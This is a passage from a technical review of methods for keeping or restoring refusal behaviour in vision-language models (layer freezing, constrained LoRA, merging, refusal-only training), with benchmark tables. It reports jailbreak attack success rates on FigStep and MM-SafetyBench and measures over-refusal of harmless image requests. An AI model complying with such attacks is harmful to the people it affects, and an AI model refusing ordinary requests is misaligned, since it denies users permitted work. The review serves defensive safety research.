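|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

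Of the three groups, only layers 6 to 14 lowered the text ASR when frozen. Freezing either of the other groups made the ASR slightly higher than with no freezing. The benefit can't just come from training fewer weights, because freezing layers 15 to 31 froze nearly twice as many layers without improving safety. It also lowered utility by 16 points, a drop not seen when the safety layers were frozen, probably because the upper layers need to adapt to images.

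The first row is suspect, however, because Lee and colleagues elsewhere give the same model a text ASR of 54.4%, an image ASR of 96.2% and an over-refusal rate of 19.6%. The row's safety figures are all within 0.2 points of those for their Vicuna model, so it may combine results from two models. Measured against the figures given elsewhere, freezing the safety layers lowered the text ASR by 13.1 points instead of 17.3, and raised over-refusal by 7.8 points instead of 2.3. With either baseline, freezing undid only about a third of the safety loss on text, since the backbone's ASR was 10.4%. In the repeat with Vicuna, freezing the same layers lowered the text ASR from 58.7% to 47.6%, the image ASR from 97.3% to 93.7%, and utility by one point.

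Freezing the safety layers can't fully protect refusals while the layers around them change. Layers 0 to 5 can send them different inputs, and layers 15 to 31 can stop using their outputs. In the earlier sketch, the safety layers might keep much of $h$, the signal that a request is harmful, while later layers still lower $b$, the general tendency to refuse. The small effect on image requests has a simpler explanation, which Lee and colleagues also favour. The safety knowledge in the original layers is mostly about text, so freezing them preserves little that could help with images.

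### Constraining the weight updates

Freezing a layer prevents all changes to it, including harmless ones. Several methods for text models let a layer change but try to preserve how it processes harmful requests. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and the columns of $X_h$ are the inputs it receives when the original model processes a set of harmful prompts. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to the weights, the layer's output for those inputs changes by $\Delta W X_h$. The methods differ in how they limit this change.

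Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, restrict the output of the update. They modify LoRA so that the trained layer becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + C\,(BA - B_0A_0), \qquad C = I - UU^\top.$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are the trainable LoRA matrices and $B_0$ and $A_0$ are their starting values, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The columns of $U$ are the 32 main directions of $W X_h$, the layer's original output on harmful prompts and safe replies to them. Multiplying by $C$ removes any part of the update that points along these directions. Training can't directly strengthen, weaken or reverse the original features, but it can add new ones at right angles to them.

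The team based the method on an experiment with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless exchanges in LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, then applied the same probes after LoRA fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer. The drop suggests that the gap in $h$ had shrunk, but the features may only have moved, in which case a newly trained probe could still separate the two kinds of exchange.

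Ordinary LoRA training on Alpaca, at rank 16, raised LLaMA-2-Chat 7B's share of harmful replies on AdvBench from 0% to 23.7%, while SaLoRA raised it to 3.5%. The safety test was fairly easy for SaLoRA, because the team computed $U$ from 70% of AdvBench and tested on the other 30%. In a separate test on commonsense questions, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% against 59.2% for LoRA, but it did worse than LoRA when $A$ and $B$ started from LoRA's usual values instead of values suited to the task.

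Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restrict the input of the update instead. Their method, GuardSpace, inserts a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $P X_h = 0$:

$$(W' + BAP)\,X_h = W' X_h = W X_h, \qquad W' = W - B_0A_0P.$$

The layer's output on the sampled harmful inputs stays the same however $B$ and $A$ change. For example, if a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts use only the first, $P$ sets the first input to zero before it reaches the update. For an input of $(3, 2)$, the original weights still receive $(3, 2)$, while the update receives $(0, 2)$.

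The input directions that an update can act on without changing the layer's outputs for $X_h$ form a null space. Zhang and colleagues find it from the covariance matrix $X_hX_h^\top$ by keeping the directions whose eigenvalues are zero, where the layer's inputs from harmful prompts have no component. A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than the layer has input dimensions, in which case few or no eigenvalues would be exactly zero. A working version would then have to treat very small eigenvalues as zero, and the layer's outputs on harmful prompts would stay only approximately the same.

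GuardSpace was tested on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on school mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the share of harmful replies from 2.4% to 56.0%, while GuardSpace kept it at 3.6% with slightly higher accuracy in mathematics (28.0% against 23.8%). Removing GuardSpace's projection brought the harmful share back to 52.0%, so the projection accounts for nearly all the protection. The harmful share was 24.8% when the projection was built from 120 prompts, and about 4% to 6% with more than 220.

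That sensitivity may help explain why SaLoRA did poorly when another team tested it. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer text models on instruction data in which 5% of the examples were unsafe. SaLoRA had an ASR of 40.58% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against 60.58% for LoRA, and 54.62% on Gemma-3-4B, where LoRA did better at 48.85%. The team gave SaLoRA 64 safety samples, far fewer than the roughly 300 its developers used. The test also differed from the original in its unsafe training data and its scoring by refusal phrases, so it isn't clear which change caused the poor results. The team's own method, CSULoRA, trims an adapter after training and reached an ASR below 2% on both models, but it needs the language model's weights from before and after the model's original safety training.

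### Adjusting the constraint to the risk

A different kind of constraint acts on the model's replies. Developers can add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the reply probabilities of the model in training and those of a frozen reference copy. A weak penalty may not preserve refusals, and a strong one can stop the model from learning its new task. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, therefore vary the strength during training:

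$$\mathcal{L}_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s_t.$$

The first loss is the usual loss on answer tokens. The risk score $s_t$ runs from 0 for data that looks safe to 1 for data that looks harmful. It comes from either a probe on the model's hidden states or a judge model applied to its replies. If $\beta_{\min}$ were 0.1 and $\beta_{\max}$ were 0.9, the penalty would get a tenth of the weight on a safe batch and nine-tenths on a harmful one.

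After 20 passes over 300 harmful examples, five text models trained without a penalty had an ASR of about 97%. With the adaptive penalty, their ASR was between 1.7% and 9.1%. An earlier method with a constraint that doesn't adapt to risk also did well, at 4.3% to 14.0%. This setting suits the method, because a model trained only on harmful data stays safest by learning almost nothing from it.

Almost all visual instruction data is harmless, so $s_t$ would stay near zero and the penalty near its minimum. If safety loss comes mainly from the small effects of hundreds of thousands of compliant answers, a risk score based on harmful content would rarely detect it. Goel and colleagues report that their method preserves safety when text models train on harmless data, but when risk scores are low, that protection would depend heavily on $\beta_{\min}$.

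SaLoRA, GuardSpace and the adaptive penalty were all designed for text models, and they appear not to have been tested in published work on visual instruction tuning. They could be applied to it, since the backbone's layers have the same form, and they might well reduce the safety loss on text. Limiting the loss on images is harder, because an $X_h$ built from harmful text prompts covers text inputs, while image vectors can point in quite different directions, where the constraint has no effect. A developer could add harmful image requests to $X_h$ after training the projector, but the constraint would then help to preserve the backbone's existing responses to them, even if it already complies. A KL penalty has the same limitation when the reference copy doesn't refuse harmful images.

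### Merging the weights of two models

Lee and colleagues got much better protection by averaging two models. These were the two copies of their visually trained LLaMA-2 model described earlier, one trained further on VLGuard and the other on more conversations about images. The merged model's weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{chat}}.$$

If $\theta_0$ stands for the shared starting weights, this is the same as

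$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + 0.4\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_0) + 0.6\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_0).$$

Merging thus applies 40% of the change from safety training and 60% of the change from the extra conversations. The merging itself requires no training, but the two models have to be trained first. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 and for the repeated experiment with Vicuna.

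| Model | Text ASR | Image ASR | XSTest over-refusal | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, visual training only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-2, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA-2, merged | 0.3% | 0.7% | – | 61.6% |
| Vicuna, visual training only | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Vicuna, VLGuard afterwards | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| Vicuna, extra conversations | 57.6% | 93.1% | 24.7% | 61.9% |
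| Vicuna, merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

The merged LLaMA-2 model kept the low ASR of the safety-trained model and lost only 2.7 points of utility compared with visual training alone. Most of the 19-point recovery in utility must have come from the yes-or-no test MME, because the safety-trained model had fallen to 2.01% on MME and had lost only eight points in total on the other two tests. This supports the view that safety training had stopped the model from giving usable answers on MME without erasing its ability to interpret images.

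Vicuna's results are more mixed. Over-refusal fell from 92.8% to 31.1% and the text ASR stayed below 1%, but utility was still 11.7 points lower than after visual training alone. Such a low ASR is surprising alongside only moderate over-refusal. If the log-odds of each behaviour had changed in proportion to the weights, the merged model would have given unsafe answers to about 16% of harmful text requests and refused about 59% of harmless questions. Log-odds need not change that way, but the result is far better than a simple compromise between the two models.

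The merged model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests better. Or it may give vague or garbled replies more often, which Llama-Guard would classify as safe and a search for refusals would not count. The second explanation would also fit Vicuna's lower utility, but it fits LLaMA-2 less well, since the merged model there still answered most visual questions correctly. Checking whether the merged models' replies to harmless XSTest questions are relevant and coherent would help show which explanation is right.

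The extra conversations may not be necessary. When Lee and colleagues merged the safety-trained LLaMA-2 model with the visually trained Tulu-2 model, utility was again 61.6%, and the ASR was 1.2% on text and 1.8% on images. A simpler control would be to average the safety-trained model with its own starting point, $\theta_0$. If that worked equally well, developers could skip the second training run and scale back the safety update. Two other merging methods, TIES and DARE, which try to reduce interference between the two sets of changes, did slightly worse than plain averaging.

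### The choice of ratio and the claim of optimality

To choose the ratio, Lee and colleagues varied the share $\alpha$ of the safety-trained model. More of it lowered the ASR and also lowered visual accuracy, and less of it did the reverse. They scored each ratio by

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(100 - \frac{\text{text ASR} + \text{image ASR}}{2}\right) + \text{utility}\right],$$

and found the best score at $\alpha = 0.4$. The merged LLaMA-2 model scores 80.5 on this measure. By the same formula, mixed training with VLGuard scores about 70 and training on VLGuard afterwards about 71.

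The score gives equal weight to one point of average ASR and one point of visual accuracy, but another developer might weight them differently. It also leaves out over-refusal, the main problem with the safety-trained model. The team chose the ratio on the same benchmarks they used to report the result, so 0.4 may not be the best value for other requests, let alone other models. Trying several ratios takes little compute because each one needs only a new average and evaluation, so a developer can repeat the sweep and include over-refusal.

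Lee and colleagues describe the merged model as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model in the comparison does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A Pareto-optimal model isn't necessarily the best overall. Mixed training has higher utility than the merged model, at 64.1%, but also a much higher text ASR, at 44.8%. The label also depends on which models and measures are compared, so a new method could overturn it. Merging the LLaMA-2 result a second time, with Tulu-2, raised the score to 81.1 and utility to 63.2%, with both ASRs at about 1%.

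Averaging every layer may reduce visual skill more than safety requires. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only the layers that seem to have drifted away from safety. For each layer, it takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained language model and those of its base version, which lacks safety training, and uses this difference to define a safety-related subspace. It then projects the layer's fine-tuning update onto this subspace and measures the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, it averages the update with that layer's update from a model trained on safety data. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

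On Qwen-2-7B, a text model fine-tuned on school mathematics, merging only selected layers with a safe model lowered the share of harmful replies from 25.3% to 8.2% and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 72.9%. Merging the whole model with the original instruction-tuned one gave 17.4% harmful replies and 69.3% accuracy. The two methods used different safe models, so the selection of layers may not account for the whole difference.

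Selective merging could suit vision-language models, because the upper layers seem to matter a lot for visual skills and could perhaps be left unchanged. But the safety subspace would come from text training, so a layer could pass the test and still handle harmful images badly. Djuhera and colleagues tested only text models. For images, the safe model's update would also need to come from training on image refusals, as it did in Lee and colleagues' merge.

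## Safety training without harmful requests

Lee and colleagues' merged model got its refusals from VLGuard, a dataset whose harmful pictures, harmful requests and reasoned refusals took some effort to assemble. Wang and colleagues tested which of these features a model learns from by changing VLGuard one feature at a time. Almost none of the changes weakened its protection against image attacks. They then trained models to refuse harmless questions about medical images, and this alone stopped nearly all the attacks on two image benchmarks. In their view, visual instruction tuning hides a model's safety training without erasing it, so refusals on almost any subject can bring it back. In their later experiments, however, the same refusals did much less when they made up only a few percent of the training data.

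### Changing VLGuard one feature at a time

The team fine-tuned four already trained LLaVA models with LoRA, each time adding 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA-1.5's training set. VLGuard puts its paired questions about safe images in one conversation. The team tried splitting these pairs into separate examples, and also removing the harmless questions altogether. They also replaced VLGuard's pictures with random ones from LLaVA's data, and its reasoned refusals with either a single plain sentence or generic reasons built on a stock phrase about the model's programming. The table shows results for the oldest and newest backbones.

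| Training data | LLaVA-1.5-7B: FigStep ASR | XSTest ASR, unsafe questions | XSTest over-refusal | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama-3-8B: FigStep ASR | XSTest ASR, unsafe questions | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 100% | 24.5% | 8.0% | 99.8% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| Full VLGuard | 0% | 3.5% | 22.8% | 0% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Conversations split | 0% | 4.5% | 21.2% | 0% | 9.0% | 17.2% |
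| Harmless questions removed | 0% | 4.0% | 23.2% | 0% | 9.0% | 17.2% |
| Images swapped | 0% | 7.0% | 20.8% | 38.4% | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| One-sentence refusals | 0% | 1.0% | 29.2% | 0% | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Generic reasons | 0% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 2.5% | 21.6% |

On MM-SafetyBench, every version reduced the ASR of all four models from at least 96% to at most 2.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the contrast between harmless and harmful questions, the content of the images and the quality of the reasons all contribute little. To explain why the quality of the reasons matters little, they cite earlier work on text models, which found that fine-tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They also scored replies by checking for refusal phrases, so the text after "I'm sorry" could not change the result.

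The exception is LLaVA-NeXT-Llama-3-8B, which still answered 38.4% of FigStep's requests after training with swapped images. It also answered as many of XSTest's unsafe questions as it had before any safety training. Wang and colleagues treat this as an isolated case, which is possible given that they ran each setting only once. But on all four models, the version with swapped images answered more unsafe XSTest questions than any other version with ordinary data, so VLGuard's own pictures may help a little. Such small differences wouldn't show up on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, because full VLGuard already brings the ASR almost to zero.

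These changes also left VLGuard's harmful requests in place, so while they show that safety training can work without harmful pictures or good reasons, they don't show whether it can work without harmful requests. Swapping the images comes closest to testing this, because some of VLGuard's instructions for harmful images only ask about the picture. When a random photograph replaces the harmful image, the model learns to refuse a harmless question.

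The quality of the answers may still affect the model's general performance. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), rewriting VLGuard's answers as step-by-step reasoning gave similar safety and preserved more of that performance, even without ordinary data in the mixture.

### Refusing harmless questions about medical images

For their own method, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 conversations from LLaVA-Med, a set of questions and answers about biomedical images. They picked one question at random from each and replaced its answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA-1.5's data, so refusals made up 28.57% of the 7,000 examples.

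Training used the usual loss on answer tokens, with the refusal sentence as the target. That sentence gave no reason for refusing, and the team left off its full stop and end-of-answer token, so the model learns to begin a refusal without learning to stop there. At test time it can go on to give its own reason. When the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B was shown a picture labelled "chemical weapons" and asked how to make the product, it declined and explained that developing such weapons is illegal.

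| Model and safety data | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | XSTest ASR, unsafe questions | XSTest over-refusal | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 96.37% | 100% | 24.5% | 8.0% | 55.10% |
| with VLGuard | 0.18% | 0% | 3.5% | 22.8% | 56.36% |
| with medical refusals | 5.60% | 0.20% | 18.0% | 9.6% | 55.92% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 97.80% | 99.80% | 15.5% | 10.0% | 57.34% |
| with VLGuard | 0.36% | 0% | 3.0% | 22.4% | 56.77% |
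| with medical refusals | 1.79% | 0% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 58.77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, none | 99.88% | 100% | 41.5% | 5.2% | 64.98% |
| with VLGuard | 0.18% | 0% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 53.15% |
| with medical refusals | 2.61% | 0% | 34.5% | 8.8% | 55.50% |
| Yi-VL-6B, none | 93.51% | 99.60% | 58.5% | 4.8% | 66.20% |
| with VLGuard | 0.18% | 0% | 7.0% | 15.6% | 59.32% |
| with medical refusals | 3.57% | 3.20% | 33.0% | 10.8% | 47.91% |

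Training on medical refusals worked almost as well as VLGuard against attacks with images. It was much less effective for plain text, where LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 18% of XSTest's unsafe questions, compared with 3.5% after VLGuard training. Wang and colleagues attribute this limit to the lack of safety content in their data.

The two LLaVA-1.5 models lost little utility. The 7B model scored 69.11% overall on ScienceQA, down from about 70%. (Two of the paper's tables give the original model's overall and image-only scores in opposite order, so the loss is either 0.4 or 1.0 points.) On VizWiz, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral lost 9 points and Yi-VL lost 18. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to the ordinary examples, which came from LLaVA-1.5's data because the other models' training data isn't public. VLGuard training with the same ordinary examples also lowered both models' scores, which supports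 this explanation, but Yi-VL scored 11 points lower with the medical refusals than with VLGuard.

The method causes almost no over-refusal on XSTest, but XSTest contains only text. The team also gave the models 1,000 ordinary requests from each of three visual datasets and counted the replies without a refusal phrase. The 7B model trained with medical refusals answered 99.9% of the requests from LLaVA-1.5's own training data, but 88.4% of those from MMInstruct, which it had not trained on. The 13B model answered 85.9% of the MMInstruct requests. Both models had answered every request before safety training, and about 99% after VLGuard training. Many of the medical questions ask for a description of the image, which is probably why the models began to refuse such requests elsewhere. Users would be unlikely to accept a model that refuses more than one in ten ordinary requests about images.

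### Whether visual training hides or erases safety

Wang and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-1.5-7B could already recognise harmful image requests, but that visual training had taught it to answer every request that came with an image, harmful or not. Its safety training data contained 28.57% refusals. If the model couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it should have refused both at about that rate. The attack success rate would then have been about 70%, and accuracy on visual questions would have fallen by 15% to 20%. Instead, the model refused almost all the harmful requests and kept its accuracy.

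The numbers fit this account fairly well. In the earlier sketch, compliance bias is a fall in $b$, the general tendency to refuse, when a request comes with an image. Reversing that fall should raise refusals of both harmful and harmless image requests. After the medical training, the log-odds of refusal rose by 6.1 on MM-SafetyBench and probably by 4 or more on MMInstruct. On XSTest's text questions, they rose by only 0.4 for unsafe questions and 0.2 for safe ones, as expected if the bias is tied to images.

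However, the models may also have been responding to the form of the requests. LLaVA-1.5's ordinary data is mostly short questions with short answers, while FigStep's requests call for long paragraphs that complete a numbered list. A model could learn to refuse unfamiliar, open-ended requests and score well without recognising any harm. On FigStep, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only one of the 500 requests, although some of them are on fairly harmless subjects. In one of the paper's examples, it refuses to list signs of arthritis. On MM-SafetyBench, Llama-Guard-3 classified only 33.92% of the original model's replies as harmful, while phrase matching counted 96.37% as harmful. Much of the measured safety gain could therefore come from refusing requests that the original model had answered harmlessly. Testing the models on FigStep-style images with harmless lists, such as the steps for baking bread,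 would show how much the form matters.

The team's supplement contains a better test, though they present it mainly as a warning about utility. They drew the refusals from LLaVA-1.5's training data instead of LLaVA-Med, so a medical subject no longer distinguished the refused questions from the ordinary ones. They again used 5,000 ordinary examples and varied the number of refusals.

| Refusals added | Share of training data | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | ScienceQA | VizWiz |
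|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96.36% | 100% | 70.12% | 55.10% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 77.98% | 92.8% | 69.16% | 53.17% |
| 200 | 3.8% | 58.33% | 73.2% | 69.32% | 53.23% |
| 500 | 9.1% | 48.45% | 30.2% | 68.22% | 53.08% |
| 1,000 | 16.7% | 29.76% | 3.6% | 66.21% | 53.82% |
| 2,000 | 28.6% | 16.85% | 1.0% | 55.20% | 53.45% |

With 2,000 refusals in its training data, the model refused 83% of MM-SafetyBench requests and 99% of FigStep requests, about three times the share of refusals in that data. The data did not link refusal to harm, so the model must already have been able to distinguish these requests to some extent, whether it recognised them as harmful or only as unusual. But its ScienceQA score fell by 15 points, close to the drop Wang and colleagues had predicted for a model that refuses indiscriminately. Training on medical refusals avoided this loss, probably because the model could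 tell medical questions from ordinary ones.

Later work suggests that refusal is partly separate from what the model perceives. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports suppressing the direction associated with refusal in the internal representations of three vision-language models, including LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. The models then answered visual questions they had previously declined, and their answers mostly matched the images. Strengthening the direction made them refuse more often, even though the images hadn't changed.

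Hidden safety may cover only harm that appears as text. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench both put words in the image, and the backbone learned about harmful words from text. According to *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), ten vision-language models refused 61% to 100% of neutral prompts when the image contained harmful text, but 10% to 93% when the image was a natural picture of something harmful. Some of the models may never have learned to refuse visual harm, and those models would have no hidden safety of that kind to uncover.

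*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports signs of such a gap in models that point at things in pictures. The researchers placed each request on a scale between typical harmless requests, which the models answer, and typical harmful ones, which they refuse. Before safety training, VisionReasoner's average was 0.08 for harmful pointing requests and 0.04 for harmless ones, so its representations barely separated the two along this scale. Safety training that included harmful requests raised the averages to 0.49 and 0.11. The scale combines recognising harm with preparing to refuse, so the low starting value doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the harm. But the training widened the difference between the averages from 0.04 to 0.38, whereas restoring a general tendency to refuse would move both by similar amounts.

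Adding an image makes some newer models more compliant and others less. In the *Safety Neurons* experiments, a harmful picture lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals of harmful text from 90.7% to 76.9%, while any image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that a blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from 12% to 63%. Adding refusals on arbitrary subjects to such a model's training data would probably make it refuse even more harmless prompts.

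### A few percent of refusals in the full training data

Wang and colleagues next added medical refusals to LLaVA-1.5's main instruction tuning, starting from Vicuna-7B and training all the backbone's weights. Adding refusals equal to 2% of the original data, about 13,000 examples, lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench but had almost no effect on the rate on FigStep. Zong and colleagues had stopped every FigStep attack by mixing in VLGuard at 0.3%.

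| Refusals mixed into LLaVA-1.5-7B's training | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | XSTest ASR, unsafe questions | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.36% | 100% | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| Medical, 2% | 58.93% | 99.4% | 23.0% | 10.8% |
| Medical, 5% | 60.12% | 99.8% | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| VLGuard, 0.3% (Zong and colleagues) | – | 0% | 4.0% | 17.6% |

The medical refusals did not harm visual accuracy in these runs, and VizWiz rose by more than a point in both. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusals without safety content must make up a large share of the data before they "awaken" the model's safety. The share seems to matter more than the number. In their short fine-tuning runs, 100 refusals made up 2% of the data and left the FigStep ASR at 92.8%, while 13,000 made up a similar share of the full data and left it at 99.4%. But the share can't explain why VLGuard succeeded with less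 than a sixth as many refusals, or why raising the medical share from 2% to 5% brought no improvement.

The most likely reason is the content of the refusals. VLGuard's refusals all involve harmful requests or pictures, which are rare in LLaVA's ordinary data, so a model can learn to refuse them without contradicting the hundreds of thousands of compliant answers. Medical refusals don't link refusal to harm. Every LLaVA-Med question in the mixture is answered with a refusal, so the model could fit the data by refusing only medical questions. Over about 5,200 training steps it may learn this narrow rule quite accurately, and more medical examples would only reinforce it. In the short runs, with fewer than 200 steps, the refusals may spread to other requests before the model has learned to tell them apart from medical questions. Measuring refusals of new medical questions after each kind of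 training could test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The two mixed experiments both used LLaVA-1.5's recipe with Vicuna-7B, trained the whole backbone and scored replies by refusal phrases. They differ in the subjects and wording of the refusals, the missing end-of-answer token and VLGuard's 1,000 ordinary answers. The two teams' undefended FigStep scores also differ by ten points, but a difference in testing of that size can't account for a gap of 99 points. Lee and colleagues' mixed VLGuard models also had low image ASRs, so Zong and colleagues' result was not a fluke. Mixing in VLGuard refusals in one run and medical refusals in another, at the same share and with the same wording, would isolate the effect of content.

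A short round of training on arbitrary refusals is a workable defence against typed words in images for a developer with a finished LLaVA-1.5 model and no harmful data, although the model then refuses noticeably more requests to describe images. VLGuard's harmful requests appear to be worth collecting for anyone training a model from the start.

### Training on threatening pictures without refusals

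Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also removed the refusals in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*. They built on work showing that a language model trained on one narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated tasks. One explanation is that models take on the character their training data implies. The team proposed that, conversely, a model trained on many threatening scenes might become more cautious.

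The researchers collected abstracts of AI safety papers and had GPT-4o-mini turn them into image-generator prompts containing words such as "ominous" and "dystopian". The generator produced 700 images of scenes such as surveillance rooms and warning displays. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 4,200 plain answers to questions such as what the scene shows or what the place is for. A filter removed question-answer pairs that a judge model scored poorly for neutrality, clarity and consistency. The researchers trained four models on the remaining data for five epochs with LoRA, keeping the image encoder frozen.

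They measured ASR on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL with GPT-4o as the judge. Before training, the average ASR was 68.71% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 38.77% for Qwen3-VL-8B. After training, all four models averaged between 14.18% and 23.76%. These rates are higher than the near-zero rates in the VLGuard papers, but those papers used phrase matching instead of a judge model, so the results are not directly comparable. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard had a FigStep ASR of 8.80%.

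The method's main advantage is that it rarely refuses harmless requests. The team measured both refusals and utility with MM-Vet, a test of ordinary visual skills scored out of 100.

| Model | MM-Vet score, VLGuard | MM-Vet score, threatening pictures | Refusals, VLGuard | Refusals, threatening pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7 | 51.0 | 8.95% | 2.62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.6 | 48.5 | 10.82% | 3.45% |
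| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 30.0 | 29.9 | 13.28% | 2.35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.9 | 24.3 | 12.65% | 1.82% |

Yang and colleagues give no MM-Vet scores for the undefended models, so these figures don't show how much either method reduced utility. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their training slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a text-based test of general knowledge, from 68.52% to 68.13%, and on MMMU from 50.56% to 50.11%.

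It is much less certain that the threatening pictures caused the improvement, because the team didn't train a model on neutral pictures with the same kinds of questions and answers. Every example teaches the model to describe a picture, and that alone might make it describe a FigStep image instead of completing the list. Training on only 50 pictures in a single visual style lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's FigStep ASR from 35.6% to between 11.2% and 13.7% across the twelve styles tested. The team takes this as evidence that the subject of the pictures matters and the style doesn't, but the result would be the same if neither mattered.

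Their comparison of four models for writing the data is also inconclusive. With 60 pictures each, GPT-4o-mini's data lowered the ASR to 12.0%, while data from three newer models left it between 22.2% and 28.8%. The team credits GPT-4o-mini's clearer threatening imagery, but each model wrote the answers as well as the image prompts, and the team also suggests that GPT-4o-mini's concise answers helped.

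An analysis of the trained model's internals gives some support to their explanation. They found an internal feature, associated with words such as "warning", "harmful" and "refuse", that became more active after training. Strengthening it in the original model lowered the ASR by 18%, and removing it from the trained model raised the ASR by 14%. The size of these effects may be exaggerated, because they chose the feature from 1,000 candidates by looking for such effects. The experiment also identifies a change in the model but doesn't show that the pictures caused it.

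If the result holds up, it would be some evidence against the compliance-bias account. All 4,200 examples answer the user's question about an image, so on that account they should have made the models more compliant. Repeating the 60-picture experiment with photographs of kitchens and parks would be an easy way to test whether the threats in the pictures matter.

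## Carrying text safety over to image inputs

Harmful text requests are much easier to collect than harmful pictures, and most backbones have already learned to refuse them. If this text safety also protected vision-language models against harmful images, developers could do without datasets such as VLGuard. Zong and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found almost no protection against FigStep's images. A few months later, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that text-only training cut the success rate of image attacks on the same model to below 8%. The two teams used different training methods and tests, and both differences seem to matter. Later work has tried to make harmful images trigger the refusals that the backbone already gives to harmful text.

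### Text refusals that stop at the image

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B twice, each time with the same 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data. One run added VLGuard, and the other added a text-only safety dataset that an earlier team had made for language models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), measured by checking responses for refusal phrases.

| Safety data | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix | FigStep | VLGuard, safe image and harmful instruction | VLGuard, harmful image |
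|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45% | 78.27% | 90.40% | 87.46% | 72.62% |
| Text only | 0% | 8.90% | 87.00% | 85.13% | 56.57% |
| VLGuard | 0% | 13.08% | 0% | 0.90% | 0.23% |

The text-only data worked well on text, and slightly better than VLGuard against the suffix attack. The model trained on it refused every plain AdvBench request, yet it answered 85% of the requests in the fifth column, where the picture is harmless and the harmful instruction is typed. Its failure on FigStep could mean that it didn't recognise harmful words in a picture, but that can't explain the fifth-column result. VLGuard's instructions may be milder than AdvBench's, but the model trained on VLGuard refused nearly all of them.

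The ordinary examples may have caused this. Only about 6% of LLaVA's instruction data is text without an image, so in the text-only run nearly all compliant answers came with an image and all refusals came without one. A model could fit that data by refusing only when there is no image. VLGuard's refusals all come with images, which rules out this shortcut. Zong and colleagues had a set of ordinary text-only examples, Alpaca, but did not report combining it with the text-only refusals.

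The mixture can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues' text-only preference training included no compliant image examples and still left an image ASR of about 90%. But that training gave only moderate protection against harmful text, so there was less safety to carry over.

### Textual unlearning

Chakraborty and colleagues reasoned that, since the language backbone writes every reply, a backbone trained not to write harmful text should avoid writing it whether the request arrives as words or as a picture. They therefore froze the image encoder and projector and trained the backbone with LoRA, using only text. Their loss has three parts:

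$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{KL}}.$$

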